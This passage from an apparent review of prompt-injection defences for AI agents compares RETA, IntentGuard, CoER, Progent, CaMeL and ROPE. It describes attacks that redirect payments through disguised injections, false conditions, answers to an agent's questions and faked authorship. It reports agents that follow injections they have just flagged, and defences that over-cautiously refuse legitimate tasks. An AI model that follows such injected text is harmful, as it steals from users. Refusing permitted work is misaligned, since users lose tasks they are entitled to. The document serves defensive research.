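| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the low attack success rates come from agents that hardly do anything. PIGuard can't distinguish helpful instructions from injected ones, so it removes both. Restricting the tools in advance preserved clean utility in Jia and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn it removes tools that the agent later turns out to need. Meta SecAlign did better than any of these, with a clean utility of 55.0% and an attack success rate of 9.0%, but it is a separate model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those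 for GPT-4o.

AgentDyn did not test Task Shield. A relevance check like Task Shield should handle honest conditions better than PIGuard does, because it can allow a step such as entering a password if that step helps complete the order. But an attacker can exploit this with a false condition that also appears to help complete the order.

The attacks in the table are also weak by current standards. On newer models without a defence, the stock attack succeeded 0.4% of the time on GPT-5-mini, 0.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% on GPT-5.1. An attack adapted by hand to the benchmark's scenarios raised these rates only to 2.1%, 3.0% and 5.6%. AgentDyn is therefore better evidence of how much defences reduce an agent's usefulness than of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

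The researchers told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents often stopped to ask when something unexpected came up, and this lowered their scores. This instruction matters because asking the user is the obvious remedy.

### What happens when the agent asks

In *ASPI*, Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking the user a question makes an agent easier to attack. They took pairs of user and injected tasks from AgentDojo and deleted from each user task one detail that only the user could supply. For example, a question about the user's next yoga class became a question about his next class. The agent had to use a tool to ask the user which class he meant, and the answer came back through the same tool. In the attacked cases, the answer contained both the missing detail and the injected task.

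The researchers had a language model write the disguised injections as answers in three styles. One implied that the sender had authority, another presented the injected task as part of the same job, and the third presented it as a condition the user already knew about.

The table compares these attacks with an injection in an ordinary tool output during the original, complete task:

| Agent model | Injection in a tool output | Injection in the answer to the agent's question |
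|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Of the ten models in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions. The agents chose when to ask, so the researchers checked the cases where all ten models had asked a question, and the gap remained. Agents that carried out the injected task often finished the user's task too, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

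The comparison in the table changes two things at once, because the agent asks a question and the injection arrives in the reply. Sehwag and colleagues also tested cases where the agent asked a question, got a clean reply, and met the injection later in an ordinary tool output. Asking then raised the attack's success rate by only 2.3 to 5.0 percentage points on the Gemini models, barely changed it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and lowered it on DeepSeek V3.2 and the two Qwen3 models. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from the agent's trust in the reply. Wording may also explain some of the gap in the table. The researchers say they kept the content of the attack fixed, but they also describe fitting each poisoned reply to the agent's question, which isn't possible with ordinary planted text.

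Sehwag and colleagues suggest three ways an attacker could influence the reply. The user may look up the answer in a document that the attacker has altered and pass on what it says. The agent may ask its question in a shared channel, such as a Slack conversation, where other people or programs can respond. Or an attacker may tamper with the software that delivers the reply. The first is the most likely in the bill example. If the agent asks which account to pay, the user will probably open the file and copy the stranger's number.

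Two defences helped only partly. On Gemini 3 Flash, a filter that removed suspicious passages from the reply cut the success rate from 35.7% to 27.0%, and a restriction on which tools the agent could use next cut it to 23.9%. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to either defence.

### More detail, or a better question

The user can give more detail at the start or answer questions later. The first option fits the finding that attacks succeed least often on fully specified requests. But Ma and colleagues compared different tasks, not vaguer and more precise versions of the same task, so their figures don't measure how much safer a request becomes when the user spells it out. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the static attack still succeeded in 43.3% of fully specified cases. Adding detail also requires the user to go through the to-do list himself, which he was trying to avoid by handing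 it over.

Agents can still ask for missing details, but ASPI's results are a reason to be careful about how they ask. The results concern free-text answers, which can include an attacker's instruction alongside the missing detail. An agent could instead show the user the exact payment it is about to make, including the account number, and accept only yes or no through a channel that nobody else can write to. The reply then couldn't contain an injected task. ASPI didn't test this kind of question, so its figures aren't evidence against it.

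How well a yes-or-no question works still depends on what the user knows. It should work well for a short list that he wrote himself, because he will notice a plumber he never hired. It works less well for the bill, because he may check the account number against the doctored file and find that it matches. To catch the change, he would need the payee's number from another source, such as last month's payment. And if the agent asks about each item on a 20-item list, he has to read the whole list and could have copied it into his request instead.

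## Making the model justify each action from the user's request

Task Shield approves an action if it helps with the user's request, so an attacker can get past it by inventing a reason why their action helps. RETA, a defence published by He et al. in June 2026, is stricter. It requires the agent to explain in writing, before each tool call, how the call follows from the request. The agent is trained to do this and acts as its own judging model.

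### Why He and colleagues think older defences fail

He et al. tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack against each. Averaged over the seven defences, this worst-case rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, the gap between the two rates was 11.5 percentage points.

Some of this gap may come from the choice of cases. The static rates cover 420 cases, but the adaptive rates cover only 40, which the researchers picked because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them. That choice can't easily explain PIGuard's results, though. The average success rate against PIGuard rose from 3.3% for static attacks to 33.8% for adaptive ones, while the rate with no defence hardly changed (33.3% and 32.1%).

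The researchers' first explanation is that these defences judge whether a tool output looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker can keep rewording that output until it passes. He can't change the user's request, so it is a better thing to check against. This description fits most of the seven defences, but Task Shield and several commercial products already compared actions with the user's request.

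Their other explanation is that training on a few styles of attack doesn't generalise. They tried to fix this by having an attacking model generate new injections and adding them to the training data, but the attacking model found two templates that worked and kept producing variations on them. After training, the average success rate of unfamiliar static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the success rate of one family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases, and clean utility fell from 61.9% to 49.5%.

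### Two conditions for every tool call

RETA trains the agent to meet two conditions in its written reasoning:

- **Naming:** the agent identifies anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect it away from the user's task.
- **Justification:** the agent's planned tool calls can be derived from the user's task alone, independently of any directive in the tool outputs.

The naming condition may not help much against a good disguise. If the agent believes the payee can't credit the bill until a second transfer arrives, it won't see the second transfer as a diversion from paying the bill.

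The justification condition should block the transfer anyway. The transfer's score in the earlier calculation depended on p, the probability that the judging model assigns to the stranger's premise, but p doesn't matter under this condition. A request to pay a bill doesn't imply a transfer to a second account, whatever is written in the file about the payee's rules, so the agent doesn't have to determine whether the claim is true. The same reasoning applies to the other connections an attacker can claim, because they all depend on text he wrote.

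The condition is hard to meet when the task needs outside data. A strict reading would stop the agent from paying the bill at all, because the amount and account number appear only in the file. The wording excludes only directives, so a looser reading would let the agent use data from the file. But an attacker could then replace the account number without writing a directive, and the payment would still appear to follow from the request.

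Legitimate instructions cause the opposite problem, because the user's request may not imply them. A shop may instruct the agent to provide a one-time password, for example, which nothing in a request to buy light bulbs implies. All of RETA's training tasks come from AgentDyn, where every task includes a helpful instruction of this kind. The agent therefore earns one reward for completing tasks that depend on outside instructions and another for reasoning that doesn't rely on them. It may learn a looser condition than the one He and colleagues wrote down.

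### How the training works

In the first stage, an attacking model writes injections against the undefended agent. It earns a reward when an injection succeeds and another for using an unfamiliar strategy. To measure novelty, a language model summarises the strategy behind each injection, and a second one rates from 1 to 5 how well a dictionary of 32 known strategies explains it. The novelty reward is

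r = 1 − (rating − 1) / 4

An injection scores 0 if the dictionary fully explains it and 1 if the dictionary can't explain it at all. The software rebuilds the dictionary every 50 training steps to include new strategies that worked, so injections that repeat them soon score lower.

He and colleagues tested whether the novelty reward produced better training data by training new defenders on attacks from five successive phases. With the reward, an unfamiliar attack succeeded 50% of the time against the first defender and 20% against the last. Without it, the success rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends favour the novelty reward, but the final rates differed by only five percentage points.

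The second stage trains the defending agent. It first learns the format by imitating runs in which a model had carried out both the user's task and the injected one, rewritten so that the agent rejects the injected task and gives its reasons. It then practises against the successful injections from the first stage. A run earns one point if the agent doesn't do the injected task and another if it completes the user task. A judging model also gives each step a score j of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two conditions the reasoning meets. For a run of L steps, the reasoning reward is the average:

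r = (j₁ + j₂ + … + j_L) / L

The reasoning reward has less weight than the other two, because an agent shouldn't profit from describing an attack well while carrying it out.

### RETA's results

The researchers tested RETA on AgentDojo's original four settings, none of which it had trained on. They used six adaptive attacks. The results on Qwen3-4B, with some of the other defences for comparison, were:

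| Defence | Average adaptive success | Most effective adaptive attack | Utility under adaptive attack | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 16.3% | 27.5% | 65.0% | 60.8% |
| PIGuard | 33.8% | 50.0% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 20.8% | 30.0% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 25.0% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.92% | 7.5% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

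In 240 attempts, six attacks on each of 40 cases, 7 succeeded against RETA and 30 against Meta SecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate was 3.75% against RETA and 5.0% against Meta SecAlign. This difference of three successful attacks is too small to show that RETA is better on that model.

RETA had the lowest utility under adaptive attack of any defence the researchers tested on Qwen3-4B. Without an attack, it completed 59 of 97 tasks, compared with 60 for the undefended agent. Its score in the travel setting fell from 13 of 20 tasks to 9, but gains in the workspace and banking settings mostly offset this drop. Writing out the reasoning also made tasks on Qwen3-4B take two to three times as long.

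To measure how much the reasoning contributes, He and colleagues trained models with and without written reasoning, using a simpler method in which the model only imitates good examples. Reasoning cut the success rate of unfamiliar static attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, but the genetic search, the most effective adaptive attack, still succeeded in 27.5% of cases (11 of 40), down from 40.0%. Reasoning also raised clean utility from 49.5% to 54.6%.

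A second comparison used reinforcement learning, the method behind the full system. When the defender was trained only against static attacks, the genetic search succeeded in 50.0% of cases. Training against the varied attacks from the first stage cut this to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning and the combined rewards cut it to 7.5%. Most of the improvement came from the variety of attacks. The last step changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

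### How much the adaptive test can show

Running six adaptive attacks takes a lot of compute, so He and colleagues used only 40 cases per model, ten from each setting. They chose cases that were already vulnerable, which makes the test harder for the defence than a random sample would. But three successes out of 40 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

The attacker may also have known less than the researchers' threat model allows. In the genetic search, the researchers gave the attacking model a description that covers only what it can observe and omits the naming and justification conditions. Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON became more successful once their attacking model had a description of the defence. An attacker who knew RETA's conditions might concentrate on changing data and avoid giving directives.

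As usual on AgentDojo, each attack took place within a single session. Both models are small, and Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer than half of its tasks even without an attack. Larger models might reason more reliably about what follows from a request, but RETA hasn't been tested on them.

### When the reasoning and the action come apart

He and colleagues read some of the runs that went wrong and found two kinds of failure, though they don't say how common each is.

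In some successful attacks, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then called the tool that carried it out. In the bill example, the agent would correctly explain that the user never asked for a second transfer and then make it. Training can leave this fault in place because the outcome rewards apply to the whole run and the reasoning reward applies to the text, so neither directly checks whether each action agrees with the reasoning before it. The researchers suggest adding a reward for that agreement at every step. A separate check that can block tool calls, like Task Shield's, might also catch some of these cases, because it could block the call even when the agent's explanation was correct.

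The other failure is excessive caution, where the agent sometimes treated everything in a tool output as unusable, including details the user's task required. Such an agent would reject the stranger's transfer but also refuse to take the payee's account number from the file. The agent made the same mistake on clean inputs, dropping necessary details or stopping early, as one would expect if it applied the justification condition too literally. The researchers propose rewarding progress at each step so that the agent learns to reject an instruction without abandoning the task, but this would require much more detailed checks than current benchmarks have.

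### IntentGuard and the source of an instruction

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes IntentGuard, a defence that also uses the model's reasoning. IntentGuard has the model list the instructions it intends to follow, without asking it to justify them, and then checks where each one came from. If an instruction came from a tool output, IntentGuard either asks the user to confirm it or masks the passage containing it and runs the model again.

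The software gets the list by inserting text into the model's reasoning. Text at the start leads the model to repeat the instructions it is about to follow, and text at the end leads it to revise the list. The model also receives a worked example in which it picks up an injected instruction halfway through and adds it to the final list. The example teaches the model to list injected instructions it is about to follow, not to resist them. Ordinary software then finds the source of each listed instruction by comparing its words with passages in the input.

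This should work well against a false condition. Even if the model believes the second transfer is necessary, IntentGuard will stop the transfer if the model lists it and the software traces it to the file. Kang and colleagues tested the defence with an adaptive attack designed to get the agent to do the injected task without listing it. Mind2Web, in the table below, is a benchmark of tasks on real websites.

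| Benchmark and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, IntentGuard | Clean utility, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 9.2% | 77.3% → 77.3% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 73.1% | 10.4% | 64.9% → 64.9% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 100.0% | 8.5% | 84.0% → 81.0% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 72.6% | 10.9% | 74.0% → 74.5% |

The weak point is that the model can follow instructions it doesn't list. The researchers compared Qwen3-32B's lists with what it did under this attack. The model carried out 10.9% of all instructions without listing them, and it listed and carried out another 19.3%. More than a third of the instructions it followed were therefore missing from its lists. These figures combine the user's instructions with injected ones, so they don't show how many of the missing instructions were the attacker's.

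A changed account number would probably get past IntentGuard too, because the model would list only the user's own request to pay as an instruction to follow. A reported fact could also be hard to trace, because if the model infers from it that it should make a transfer, the instruction it lists may not match any text in the file.

IntentGuard treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, including the items on a user's own to-do list. Kang and colleagues argue that the only secure solution is for the user to mark the list as trusted. They report no false alarms on tasks without attacks, which is a little surprising, since a few AgentDojo tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file or on a web page. They didn't test IntentGuard on AgentDyn, where legitimate instructions of this kind are much more common.

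### CoER and training against an attacker that also learns

RETA trains its attacking model against a fixed agent. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the attacker and defender together, so that each must respond to the other's improvements. The attacker can plant text at several points in one run and sees what the agent did after each attempt. In one shopping task, the agent ignored the first injection and decided to search more widely. The attacker based its next injection on that decision, describing the search results as incomplete and falsely saying that the full catalogue was locked until the agent completed a verification.

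CoER doesn't require the defender to justify its actions. The reward depends only on the outcome:

| Outcome of the run | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| User task completed, injected task not done | 1.0 |
| Neither task done | −0.2 |
| Injected task done | −1.0 |

An agent that pays both the bill and the stranger gets −1.0 here, whereas in RETA it would still earn the point for completing the user task. The attacker and defender also train against earlier versions of each other, which helps the defender stay resistant to old attacks.

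After the joint training, Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, perform tasks while the trained attackers tried to hijack them. They kept the runs in which the stronger model finished the task safely, added some runs without an attack, and trained the defender to imitate the resulting 5,760 runs.

They tested the result on 1,187 cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On Qwen3.5-9B, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, and the share of cases in which the agent completed the user task without doing the injected one rose from 39.6% to 76.2%. Joint training alone had reduced the success rate only to 25.8%, so the imitation stage was essential. A separate comparison gives the success rates for different combinations of the two stages:

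| Defender before imitation | Examples recorded under fixed attacks | Examples recorded under trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Jointly trained model | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Imitating the stronger models' behaviour under fixed attacks lowered the attack success rate to 15.0%, even without joint training. Joint training helped further by producing a better starting point and supplying attackers for the recorded examples.

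The 0.2% figure depends on the attacker. When four of the trained attackers each had two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 4.97% of cases. These attackers use the same underlying model as the defender and supplied attacks for its training. On AgentLAB, a benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the success rate was 14.1%, down only slightly from 15.8% for the jointly trained model before the imitation stage. The imitation stage therefore removed nearly all the successes of familiar attackers but very few of GPT-5.4's, although it did help the agent complete more tasks safely.

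CoER was also trained on variants of tasks from the same seven settings as the main test, while RETA was tested in settings that weren't in its training. Their results therefore can't be compared directly.

In a separate run, the original model and CoER each completed 127 of 157 clean tasks, but their results differed by setting. CoER completed 11 of the 16 banking tasks, compared with 15 for the original model, and 12 of the 20 shopping tasks, compared with 7. AgentDojo's stock attack was also most effective against CoER in banking, where it succeeded in 10.4% of cases.

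CoER's defender can behave very differently from RETA's, as one set of recordings shows. A user wanted light bulbs, and an injection asked the agent to send out a phone number. The original model bought the bulbs and sent the number. The jointly trained model identified the message as phishing and refused. After the imitation stage, the model bought the bulbs without sending the number or mentioning the injection, which would fail RETA's naming condition. CoER's results suggest that an agent can resist attackers like those in its training without explaining itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether written justification would help it against unfamiliar attackers such as GPT-5.4.

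## Limiting actions by prior permission and by the source of values

RETA and CoER train a model to resist the stranger's text after reading it, and IntentGuard relies on the model to list any instruction it picked up from that text. A different approach limits what the agent can do, even if the text misleads it. Software can work out the permitted actions from the user's request before the agent opens any file, or it can block a payment when the account number comes from text that a stranger could have written. In both cases, fixed rules decide whether a tool call runs, whatever reasons the stranger gives.

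### Progent: a list of permitted calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job requires. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then gets an error message and carries on with the task.

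A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before any outside text arrives. That policy may be too narrow. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a Slack post summarizing recent messages, which requires other tools.

Progent therefore updates the policy during the run. The model first decides whether an update might be needed, without reading the latest tool output. If so, it reads the output and proposes a new policy. An attacker may have written part of that output, so Progent compares the new policy P′ with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, P′ takes effect automatically only when

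A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, makes this comparison. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval, either from the user or from a setting the user has chosen. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

With the disguised bill, the first policy can't name the payee's account because the user hasn't given it. The model might leave payments out of the policy until the agent has read the file, which would make every payment an expansion. If the stranger's false condition convinces the model, it may propose rules for both accounts, but the user can still reject the second rule, and Progent will then block that transfer. If the user has set Progent to deny all expansions, it blocks both payments.

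Alternatively, the model might allow payments to any account from the start. The second transfer is then allowed unless a later update restricts payments to the payee's account, and the model that writes the update has already read the stranger's explanation. A rule that permits only the payee's account blocks the second transfer however the explanation is worded, but the wording can influence which accounts the model includes in the rule.

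Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though they automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. The first policy without updates reduced it to 2.5%. Human review reduced it to zero, but they assumed the reviewer would recognise a malicious address, and a user looking at two unfamiliar account numbers from a bill might not know which one is malicious.

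Three adaptive attacks, including one that told the model to permit the attacker's tools, raised the success rate only slightly. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools that seemed closely related to the user's task because of their names and descriptions. The model that writes the policy can therefore make the same mistake as a model that checks relevance.

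### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the course of the task in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but it has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. A simplified program for the bill might be:

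```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = extract("account and amount", bill)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The quarantined model does the extraction in the second line. Even if it accepts the disguised bill's claim that the payee needs a second transfer, the program contains only one payment and the quarantined model can't add another. The extra transfer is therefore never proposed and doesn't need to be judged.

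*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the program then uses. If the model extracts the stranger's account number instead of the payee's, the third line pays the stranger.

CaMeL deals with this by tagging each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an email, and the address is still marked as untrusted when it reaches the sending tool. An account number from the bill would likewise stay marked as coming from the file. A policy that blocks payments to such numbers stops the theft but also the genuine payment, because the payee's number has the same tag.

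Writing the program first also makes ordinary work harder. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs a description of the output's format. The researchers had to add these descriptions to the tools in two benchmarks to make CaMeL reasonably useful. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

Unexpected steps are a more serious problem. If a shop asks for a one-time password halfway through a purchase and the program has no step for it, the purchase fails. This may help explain why CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. CaMeL also needs detailed security policies for each setting, and a lack of suitable ones could have contributed.

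### ROPE: tracing a value to a source the user chose

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its own steps and checks only the arguments that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Before deployment, the developer lists every tool that can change something outside the agent, along with its sensitive arguments, and gives each of these arguments a default rule. A language model called the router then adjusts the rules for each request. The router reads the request and trusted facts about the user's account, but never tool outputs.

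Most of the rules accept values from one or more of these sources:

- the user's request and verified identity
- content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as an email from Alice's verified address
- the user's own records, such as past payments

Software labels each incoming text by where it came from, regardless of its content. When the agent proposes a call at step t, ROPE checks each sensitive value v. If the rule for that argument relies on sources, the call can run only if

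v ∈ Admₜ(rule)

where Admₜ(rule) is the set of values that appear in full in the texts the rule accepts at that point. The words "in full" matter because evil.com is also part of notevil.com, and a trusted message that mentions the second address shouldn't authorise the first.

Ma and colleagues prove that rewording an injection can't change ROPE's decision about a given value. For example, the stranger could give the same account number in a crude note or a disguised one. The router has read neither note, so the rules are the same for both. The software labels both notes as untrusted, so the accepted texts are also the same. ROPE's decision depends only on the account number, the rule and the accepted texts, so it must be the same for both notes. The disguised note may be better at getting the agent to attempt the transfer, but ROPE will still block it.

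Under ROPE's default rule, a payment's recipient must appear in the user's request or come from a named, authenticated source. An ordinary file doesn't qualify even if the user names it, because anyone might have written in it. ROPE therefore blocks both the second transfer and the genuine payment. In one test without any attack, a user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The agent found the right account and amount, but ROPE blocked the payment.

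The user could avoid this by asking the agent to pay the bill to the same account as last month. The router could then require the account number to come from his payment history, which would allow the payee's number and block the stranger's.

The proof that values come from accepted sources holds only if the developer's list is complete, the platform's labels are accurate, and attackers cannot write to the user's records. An attacker might try to get around the last condition in two steps, by having the agent save his account number in a record and then pay the account listed there. ROPE guards against this if anything the agent writes to a record has to pass a check at least as strict as the one on the later payment. But if the user names Alice as a source and she forwards the doctored bill, ROPE would probably accept the stranger's account number because it arrives in an email from her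 address.

### Adaptive attacks on the three designs

Ma and colleagues included all three designs in their AutoDojo tests. Four of ROPE's five authors also worked on AutoDojo, so this isn't an independent test of ROPE. Each cell below gives clean utility on AgentDojo, then the adaptive attack's success rate. The ROPE figures for Gemini and DeepSeek combine the results published for each setting.

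| Agent model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL | ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7%, 52.4% | 63.2%, 7.7% | 26.3%, 0.0% | 59.6%, 4.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2%, 8.7% | 73.7%, 1.5% | 52.6%, 1.8% | 66.7%, 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2%, 34.7% | 57.9%, 3.6% | 28.1%, 0.3% | 59.6%, 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5%, 16.5% | 78.9%, 4.6% | 38.6%, 0.5% | 73.7%, 1.5% |

The attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, the fifth model, in only 1.8% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.5% with any of the three defences.

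CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it reduced utility the most on four of the five models. All seven successful attacks against it on GPT-5.4-mini were in the travel setting. One injected task there only requires the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its reply. A check on tool calls can't stop that, so this task probably accounts for the seven failures.

Ma and colleagues report that Progent and ROPE reduce clean utility by at most 7 points, which holds for the models in their main analysis (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Progent reduced it by nearly 11 points and ROPE by about 16. On GPT-5.4-mini, ROPE reduced it by more than 10.

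Adapting the attack made less difference here than it did for the filters. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent's rate fell slightly, from 8.2% under the static attack to 7.7% under the adaptive one, but on Gemini it rose from 1.5% to 3.6%. Progent's rates are probably too low, for the same reason as DRIFT's.

Half of the 30 successful attacks against Progent on GPT-4o-mini were in banking. No banking attack succeeded against ROPE on any of the four models in the table. ROPE's failures on GPT-4o-mini were mostly in Slack, where an attack can work through a message's content rather than its recipient.

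On AgentDyn, where tasks depend on instructions in outside text, the adaptive attack's results were:

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini, clean utility | GPT-4o-mini, attack success | Gemini 2.5 Flash, clean utility | Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 59.1% | 36.7% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 12.7% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| ROPE | 43.3% | 2.9% | 25.0% | 0.7% |

With Progent, the agent on Gemini completed one task out of 60. ROPE did much better, but its own paper reports a clean utility of only 36.7% on GPT-4o-mini. That is four tasks fewer than in the AutoDojo test, so small differences in these figures don't mean much.

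The ROPE evaluation also included attacks from AgentLAB that spread an injected task over emails, calendar entries and files, so that no single text looks suspicious. On GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded in 71.0% of cases without a defence, 8.7% with Progent and none with ROPE. Building up a story gradually may make an attacker more convincing, but a value such as an account number still comes from text the attacker wrote.

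### When a model writes the rules

All three designs use a language model to set limits for each task. At the start, that model reads only trusted text, so a stranger can't manipulate it, but it can still make the rules too broad. Ma and colleagues measured this by giving ROPE four different routers, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentDyn's 60 tasks:

| Router | Default rules loosened | Attack success rate (static) |
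|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 1.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17 | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67 | 5.8% |

When the researchers stopped the routers from loosening any default, the attack success rate fell to zero for all four. But clean utility with the three cheaper routers was then only 15.0% to 18.3%, compared with 36.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 without this restriction.

They also replaced the router with fixed policies. One accepted any value the agent found in its environment, and 30.6% of attacks succeeded. A formal guarantee that software will enforce the rules therefore gives little protection if the rules are too broad. Another policy accepted only values from the user's request. It stopped every attack but halved clean utility, from 36.7% to 18.3%.

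Another problem with Progent is that its model reads outside text when it updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the model to relax the policy during an update. Shi and colleagues address this by requiring approval for any expansion of permissions. This works if the approver can tell a necessary permission from a harmful one. If approval is automatic, the model that has read the outside text effectively decides which permissions to add.

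AutoDojo found limited evidence of this weakness. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, attacks on Progent succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases where the user's request left the action open, but in only 13 of the other 365. Policies for open requests depend more on outside text, which may explain the difference, but 24 cases are too few to be sure.

### Harm that the rules don't cover

Across both benchmarks, 51 static attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, with no tool call involved. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. In one case, the user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link that the attacker had put in the article. ROPE allowed the message because the user had chosen Alice as the recipient and ROPE has no rule about what a message may contain.

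In the last seven, the user had let outside text alone determine a sensitive value. None of the 51 contradicts the proof, which covers only arguments whose rules require an accepted source. For payments, the default list includes the recipient but not the amount, so a stranger who raised the total on a bill could still make the user overpay the correct recipient.

Progent has similar limits. It doesn't check the agent's replies, and it can't prevent an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. Its rules apply to one call at a time, so a rule that permits a payment to a particular payee also permits the agent to make that payment twice.

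*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that an attacker who can see the arguments of the tool calls CaMeL blocks may learn private data from them. The attacker learns nothing if he sees only which tool CaMeL blocked.

### Is refusing the bill the right price?

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE without an attack in 411 runs, each with one agent model attempting one task. The agents failed in 215 runs. ROPE had refused a call in 96 of these failures, and in 83 of those 96, the value the agent needed appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. ROPE therefore refused legitimate work of this kind in about a fifth of all runs.

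The case for accepting these refusals depends on the argument about identical text, because a rule based on source must either accept both account numbers in the file or refuse both. A missed bill is usually easier to fix than a stolen payment, and the user can get the bill paid by supplying the account number himself.

Some open requests remain possible. In one AgentDyn task, a user asks the agent to follow John's emailed instructions for updating a code repository. ROPE can allow this because the platform has verified John's address and the user has named him. DRIFT rejected a step because it wasn't in the plan it had made from the request. A to-do list on a web page is harder to handle because the platform may have no record of who wrote each line.

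The objection is that people will switch off a defence that keeps getting in their way. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often this happens. Shi and colleagues' test with automatic approval comes closest, but it simulates a user who keeps Progent on and approves everything, rather than one who switches it off.

Still, a simple calculation shows how much it could matter. If users switch the defence off for a share d of their tasks, the average attack success rate is

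d × (rate without the defence) + (1 − d) × (rate with it)

On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence, 0.0% with CaMeL and 4.4% with ROPE. Users who turn CaMeL off for more than about 8% of their tasks would be less secure than users who always keep ROPE on, assuming those tasks are attacked as often as the rest.

I think 8% is easy to imagine, since the agent completed 15 of 57 tasks with CaMeL and 38 without it. Refusing to pay one doubtful bill is reasonable, but an operator choosing a defence must also consider how many refusals users will tolerate. Users would have less reason to turn off the whole defence if they could approve a single blocked payment, though they would need to check the account number against something other than the bill.

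## The risk that remains in use

A perfect relevance check would limit the agent to steps that the user's request calls for. An attacker could still change the details of those steps, such as the account number in a payment, the link in a message or the address that a document goes to.

An attacker can also influence a choice that the user left to the agent. If the user asks for a good hotel, an injection that recommends the attacker's hotel, as in AgentDojo's travel setting, is relevant to the request. It's hard to say where such an attack begins, because honest hotels also write their websites to win bookings.

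A false claim can do more damage, because the agent may take whatever steps would be right if it were true. The most dangerous false claims are about whom the agent should trust.

### Agent data injection

An agent often decides whether to trust a piece of text by looking at who wrote it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can fake this authorship information.

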